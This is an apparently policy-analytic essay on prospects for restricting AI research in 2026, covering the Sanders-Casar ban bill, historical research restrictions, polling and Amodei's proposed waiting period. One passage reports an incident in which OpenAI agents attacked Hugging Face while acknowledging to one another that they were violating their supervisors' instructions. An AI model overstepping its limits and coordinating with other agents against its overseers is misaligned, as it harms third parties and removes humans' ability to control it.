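| National data center moratorium | Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Data center developers | Referred to a Senate committee in March |

Leaders of AI companies have mostly supported slowing down only if everyone else does too. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar statement in February. When Amodei publicly called for a slowdown in September, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call.

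In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), Sanders and Casar remind AI companies of their earlier conditional promises to pause. Such promises are easy to make while the condition looks unlikely to be met. Anthropic dropped its own unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Still, the condition suggests that these companies might accept a rule that also binds their competitors.

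Some AI company employees want stronger action. More than 1,100 signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Fewer have endorsed a ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, both gave statements in favor of the Sanders-Casar bill, though Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer.

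The White House is the main obstacle to a pause or ban in the United States. At the United Nations in September, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". President Xi Jinping of China visited Washington the same week, and Sanders urged the two leaders to agree on a ban. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked them only for basic inspections and safety standards. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). He and Casar will have to reintroduce their bill in the new Congress, and Trump could veto it.

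## What the historical record implies for AI restrictions

The history of research restrictions, from embryos to encryption, suggests the following argument about AI:

1. Governments have adopted and kept restrictions mainly when few powerful groups lost by them.
2. The restrictions that lasted usually had a target that was easy to define.
3. A visible event or a moral objection created the demand for them.
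4. AI now has the public demand. But powerful companies would lose by many of the proposed restrictions, and the most dangerous research is hard to define.
5. Restrictions that cost those companies little, or that apply to something officials can count, are therefore more likely to pass and last than a general ban on advanced AI research.

The argument generalizes from about a dozen cases, most of them American. It is about what governments will do, not what they should do.

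### The main cases compared

| Instrument | Case | Who bore the cost | Who could block it | Trigger | Duration | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding limit | US stem cell rule | Scientists who relied on federal grants | Congress, with enough votes to override a veto | Moral objection to destroying embryos | 2001–2009 | American follow-on research 35–40% below the expected level, then a recovery |
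| Funding limit | US pause on gain-of-function research | Influenza and coronavirus laboratories | The White House, or Congress by law | Safety lapses at federal laboratories | 2014–2017 | No estimate |
| Funding limit that works as a ban | US embryo-editing rider | Would-be parents and fertility clinics | Either chamber of Congress, or the president | Objections to inherited changes | Since 2015 | No lawful clinical trials |
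| Disclosure requirement | US weather modification law | Cloud-seeding companies | Congress or the president | Neighbours who blamed pilots for droughts and floods | Since 1971 | No sign of less research |
| Disclosure requirement | German register of GM plantings | University scientists and seed companies | Parliament and the courts | Demands from beekeepers and organic farmers | Since 2005 | Trials fell from dozens of sites to none, partly for other reasons |
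| Secrecy rule | Wartime patent orders | Inventors and the engineers who came after them | Military agencies | The Second World War | Up to about five years | 15% more citations for secret patents from 1945 than from 1940 |
| Secrecy rule | US encryption export licences | Software companies and cryptographers | Courts and the Commerce Department | The spread of civilian cryptography | Until 2000 | Slower spread of strong encryption; lost sales |
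| Ban | German embryo law | Embryo researchers | Parliament | Moral objection | Since 1990 | Ten restrictive countries wrote 28% of other stem cell papers but 11% of those on human embryonic cells |
| Ban | State geoengineering bans | Startups and possible field researchers | Governors and legislators | Belief in chemtrails | Since 2024 or 2025 | Little research to stop |
| Ban | Biological Weapons Convention | Military laboratories | Each government, for itself | Fear of cheap weapons of mass destruction | Since 1975 | No estimate; a large Soviet violation |
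| Failed ban | US bill against all human cloning | Scientists who wanted to clone embryos | 41 senators | Dolly the sheep | Never passed | None |

Only the stem cell rule and the wartime secrecy orders have estimates of their effects based on a careful comparison group. The record is therefore a better guide to how restrictions pass and end than to how much research they prevent.

### Who loses by a restriction

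Restrictions are easier to pass when their opponents are weak. The embryo-editing rider burdened a small number of would-be parents, while the government relaxed the encryption rules after they drove away some of a large industry's foreign customers. But weak opposition isn't enough to get a restriction passed. Of the 33 states that considered geoengineering bans and had no cloud-seeding program, 30 didn't enact a ban. Congress never banned cloning a baby, though hardly any of its members defended it.

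Strong companies sometimes accept restrictions that cost them money. Chemical manufacturers accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because the treaty limited trade with countries outside it. A rule's effect on rivals can matter to a company as much as the rule's cost, which helps explain why AI executives have offered to slow down if everyone else does.

Explaining a group's defeat by its weakness is circular if the defeat is the only evidence that it was weak. Stem cell scientists looked weak in Washington in 2001, yet three years later California voters approved $3 billion for their field. Predictions require a measure of power that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as a group's money or the number of places where it can stop a bill.

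By that measure AI companies are very strong. A political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. A federal bill has to pass the House, usually win 60 votes in the Senate and avoid a veto, so opponents can block it at any of these stages. Supporters of a restriction will probably need at least some of the leading companies on their side.

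### How easy the target is to define

Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research has lasted partly because inspectors can check compliance by counting days. Yet governments also adopt vague rules. The American pathogen policy of 2026 depends on whether an experiment could have "significant negative societal consequences", but sets no threshold. Whether work violates the Biological Weapons Convention depends on the laboratory's purpose, and governments have kept the convention in force for half a century despite the Soviet violation.

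A simple definition therefore matters more for applying a rule than for passing it. When a rule is vague, officials decide what it covers, and cautious scientists avoid any research it might cover.

AI restrictions have one target that officials can count, the computation used to train a model. But unlike the 14-day limit on embryo research, which marks the same stage of development every year, a compute threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Even at the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, a legislature would have to lower a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵ in just over two years to cover the same abilities.

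### What creates the demand

Safety lapses at federal laboratories prompted the 2014 pause on pathogen research, and He Jiankui's experiment helped save the embryo-editing rider in 2019. The cloning of Dolly the sheep caused at least as much alarm as either but led to no federal law. An event can draw attention to a subject without getting people to agree on a remedy. Restrictions don't require an accident either, since biologists paused their own experiments in 1974 before anything had gone wrong.

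The AI incidents of 2026 have helped those who want restrictions. Sanders cited the attack on Hugging Face when announcing the bill to ban superintelligence. According to Axios, the OpenAI agents had acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, which makes the episode hard to dismiss as a software bug.

The public can only react to incidents it hears about. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two from 2026, one involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and the other a security breach at an Australian government health website. OpenAI filed no report about RubyGems and hasn't said whether it told European regulators about the Australian breach. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of the European reporting duty may be part of the reason. A stronger reporting duty could make later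 restrictions more likely by revealing the incidents that create demand for them.

### Funding limits when companies pay for the research

A federal funding limit on AI research would be relatively easy to pass but would barely slow the leading companies. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024. Federal civilian agencies spent about $1.8 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2023, roughly a sixtieth as much. The gap has probably grown since. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $650 billion on capital investments that year, mostly data centers and chips.

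In stem cell research, private funding was roughly equal to public funding, so the conditions on federal grants affected a large part of the field. In AI, such conditions would mostly affect universities. Some university scientists test companies' models and check the companies' safety claims, so cutting their grants could reduce what the public knows about frontier AI without making it less capable.

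The government can still influence AI companies through procurement. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The same month, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his standard of ideological neutrality. A later president could likewise require outside audits or a waiting period without asking Congress. But a company could refuse a $200 million contract if the conditions threatened its main business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have more to lose because they also sell the government a great deal of cloud computing.

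Subsidies can carry conditions too. The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave manufacturers money to build semiconductor plants in the United States and restricted recipients from expanding advanced production in China for ten years. More than 30 states exempt data centers from some sales taxes, and they could limit those exemptions to companies that accept safety rules. The states would then be using financial incentives to control work they don't fund, as with the pathogen policy's conditions on whole universities.

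Congress could also end the tax deduction for research costs. A profitable company that deducts $100 of research costs saves $21 at the federal corporate rate, so the research costs it $79. Without the deduction, it would cost $100, or 27 percent more. That would discourage some projects, but it wouldn't stop a company that expected a model to earn many times its cost, and it would have little immediate effect on a startup with no taxable profit.

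### Five objections to banning research

In *The Problems with Forbidding Science* (2009), Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope gave five reasons to doubt that law is a good tool for restricting research. They argued that law is too imprecise for complex, fast-moving science, that nations can't easily enforce rules on an international activity, and that the consequences of a restriction are hard to predict. They added that legislatures are slow to act and that improper influences can sway lawmakers and regulators.

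The criticism that research restrictions are imprecise applies well to AI. American officials suspended tuberculosis studies because a definition of restricted research might cover them, and South African lawyers still disagree about whether one sentence in the law bans embryo editing. The transformer's inventors would not have expected a ban on better general-purpose models to cover their work. Britain reduced the problem by setting one numerical limit in its law and letting a regulator decide on individual projects. An AI law could more easily create a similar regulator than set a similar limit.

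Evidence is mixed on whether national restrictions push research abroad. A New York clinic finished a banned procedure in Mexico, and some stem cell scientists emigrated. But human cloning has stayed unused even where it is legal, because demand is small and scientists disapprove. AI research has large commercial demand and faces little disapproval, so it is more likely than cloning to move to countries without restrictions, unless the few countries that control advanced chips cooperate.

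Restrictions have had unplanned effects. Bush's stem cell rule helped persuade California to fund the field. The encryption rules led engineers to build weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and Vermeer connects that practice to security flaws discovered as late as 2023 in a radio system used by emergency services. A limit on training compute could similarly encourage researchers to find methods that need less of it. But the consequences of allowing research are also hard to predict, so this uncertainty is a better argument for reversible rules than for no rules.

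Inertia is a bigger problem for rules that only Congress can change than for rules that an agency can change. Congress renews its embryo riders almost automatically, whereas NIH relaxed its genetic engineering rules repeatedly within six years. But rules that are easy to change may not last. Biden required AI companies to report to the government without a new law, and Trump ended the requirement in the same way less than 15 months later.

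The chemtrail bans are the best evidence that legislators can pass a law for bad reasons. The Cambridge citizens' board is good evidence that the public can also decide well, because ordinary residents heard both sides and reached a sensible compromise. Improper influence could also work against AI restrictions, since AI companies can spend far more on lobbying than most of their critics.

Marchant and Pope preferred softer tools, such as professional norms, codes of conduct and limits on publication. These worked in a small field for seven months beginning in 1974, but did not stop He Jiankui. AI companies' voluntary rules have been unstable. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that November it adopted a new kind of delay.

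### How common restraint really is

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, thinks people underestimate how often governments give up promising technologies. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists many examples. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. The physicist Edward Teller imagined a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year program to build "machines that think".

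Maas argues that cases of restraint are easy to overlook because an unbuilt weapon leaves little trace, while a failed arms treaty is memorable. People who do learn of a cancelled project often assume it could never have worked. Maas thinks this assumption is sometimes hindsight, and that a few governments stopped because of the risks, a treaty or public pressure.

However, many of the examples involve little restraint in the ordinary sense. High costs helped end work on nuclear-powered aircraft, and a dispute within the French elite ended the hovertrain project. Maas concedes that some governments thought a technology was unworkable, too expensive or unnecessary. If a government drops a project it no longer wants, we have little reason to expect it would drop a profitable one. The list also leaves out technologies that governments considered restricting and then built, so it can't be used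 to estimate how often restraint succeeds.

The list does show that governments don't always build whatever might give them an advantage. Maas is still cautious about AI. He found that past restraint was easier when a technology needed years of work before it earned any money, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged these features absent or weaker in AI. The first two are still missing, because AI products earn money at every stage and several companies compete to build them, but public dislike of AI has become much stronger since then.

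### Comparisons with nuclear weapons and other technologies

Vermeer's RAND study compares AI with four earlier technologies, and each comparison suits a different situation. If dangerous AI needs scarce equipment that governments can monitor, nuclear controls are a useful model. If AI poses little danger, governments could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as the United States did with the internet. If AI is both dangerous and easy to build, Vermeer recommends the cooperative approach of the early genetic engineers and warns against copying the encryption rules.

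The chips used to train frontier AI are currently expensive and hard to hide, like nuclear material, while published model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software. This is a reason to expect controls on chips and training to last longer than controls on copying.

Nuclear weapons have also spread less than people expected. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only ten have ever built or acquired them, and South Africa later gave them up. But governments began with a monopoly on the technology, and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown the danger. Vermeer doubted in 2024 that AI would ever inspire the same fear, and predicted that a moratorium on AI research would probably fail without agreement on the risks. He noted that even many signatories of a 2023 call for a pause had ignored it.

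*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often include the caveat that the two cases differ. Private companies lead AI development, software is harder to monitor than uranium, and governments don't agree about the danger. Hatz argues that such differences can make the comparison useful, for instance by showing that inspectors would do better to track chips than code.

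Between 1944 and 1951, according to the review, American leaders seriously considered handing control of dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The proposal would normally have seemed naive, but the bomb had made people willing to discuss it. The Soviet Union still rejected the American plan, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. A shock can therefore make a radical plan politically plausible for a few years without making it acceptable to a rival. An AI treaty that froze the United States in the lead would face the same problem.

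### Rivals, investors and companies that ask for rules

Competition with China is the most common argument against slowing down. Trump has cited it, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) lists the danger of authoritarian states building advanced AI first as one reason to reject a pause. Weapons treaties suggest that rivalry is a serious obstacle to restrictions but not always a decisive one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban biological weapons at the height of the Cold War, but American officials thought those weapons had little military use, and few officials in Washington or Beijing think the same of AI. The two governments have at least begun to cooperate on a smaller scale, and Amodei praises the White House for steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

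Competition among American companies may be as hard to restrain. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in 2026 that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, even leaving China aside, because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk later backed Amodei's September call to slow down, but without committing to anything. Shortly before Amodei announced his own company's delays on 30 November, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini model (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

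Private finance adds to the pressure to release new models. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and later that month adopted a 14-day waiting period, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, presents the shorter wait as a sign of investor pressure. That is plausible, but a company whose rivals weren't waiting at all would have reason to choose a short wait even without shareholders.

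Biologists warned about their own research in the 1970s, then lobbied against a permanent federal regulator. AI companies now want different kinds of regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found much more detailed on overriding state laws than on how to measure danger or who should assess it.

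A company can therefore support regulation in general and still mainly want relief from state regulation. Others have been slow to adopt the executives' plans. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* described policymakers in September as struggling to find consensus, and Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic for Amodei's latest proposals. The executives' support is still useful to legislators, who can now quote it when someone claims that regulation would destroy the industry.

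### What the polls measured

Polls show broad support for restraint, but the answers depend on the question. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two policies. Eighty percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent wanted to develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. The question is relatively informative because it includes a drawback of keeping the rules, slower development.

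The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn. It found that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. The 64 percent combines support for a conditional ban with support for a permanent one, and Congress would have to choose between the two.

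In October 2026, AP-NORC, a research center run with the Associated Press, published a national poll in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The match with the 2025 figure is a coincidence, since the questions were different. People who think AI is developing too fast may still oppose legislation to slow it.

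AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) also reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. That goal is easy to agree with, so it is more revealing that slightly under half considered competing with China highly important. This suggests that voters find the main argument against slowing down less persuasive than politicians do.

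CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters in a study by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These findings are compatible because a voter may want better chatbots while opposing superintelligence.

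Majority support also doesn't guarantee a law. Both chambers of Congress voted to expand stem cell funding in 2006 and 2007, but Bush vetoed the bills both times. AP-NORC found that 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so a politician who blocks a restriction may not lose many votes.

### The Sanders-Casar ban as a test case

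Public demand for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is strong, but its economic cost would be high. It would pause the main work of some of the world's richest companies, affect all those companies' investors and threaten violators with dissolution. Its definition of superintelligence might also cover models that people already use. Opponents could block the bill in either chamber of Congress or rely on Trump's veto.

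The failed cloning bills are the closest precedent. Almost nobody wanted cloned babies, and Congress might have passed a ban on them alone, but the leading bill also banned cloning for research and lost the support of senators who wanted that research. Sanders and Casar similarly want to ban superintelligence, which most voters dislike, but would also pause AI development that many people find useful. A bill against superintelligence alone would probably win more votes.

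Even that narrower bill would face opposition that a ban on cloned babies did not. No large company had planned to sell clones, whereas several AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence and have raised money on that promise. The bill would also need a definition that excluded existing products, and the companies would dispute its wording.

Sanders and Casar's proposal partly addresses foreign competition. It would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. But the domestic ban would not depend on those agreements being reached first, so critics could still argue that it would help China in the meantime.

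### The waiting period as a test case

Amodei's proposal would cause less delay, at least in its 14-day form. For a company that builds four generations of models in two years, waiting 14 days for each generation would add 56 days in total, even if all work stopped during the wait, compared with eight months to a year under the longer version. The company with the best model would lose the most, so its rivals have some reason to support the rule.

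Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls that "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The delay is evidence that his proposal is sincere, but it also shows why a company would hesitate to accept 90 days unless the law bound its competitors too.

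A waiting period for AI models would be hard to define, partly because companies could dispute when it starts. British embryologists can count days from fertilization, but developers often keep adjusting a model after its main training run, so a company could argue about when the model was finished. The law would also have to say which models advance the frontier and what counts as using one to improve the next. For example, an engineer who asks the new model to fix a data-processing program might be doing routine maintenance or helping to train its successor.

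Outsiders cannot see such use without access to the company's systems, so Amodei's plan depends on the evaluators he wants to place inside companies, much as the British limit depends on inspectors. He writes that Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord on superintelligence has encouraged similar steps across the industry. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave, so enforcing a waiting period would require a legal right of access.
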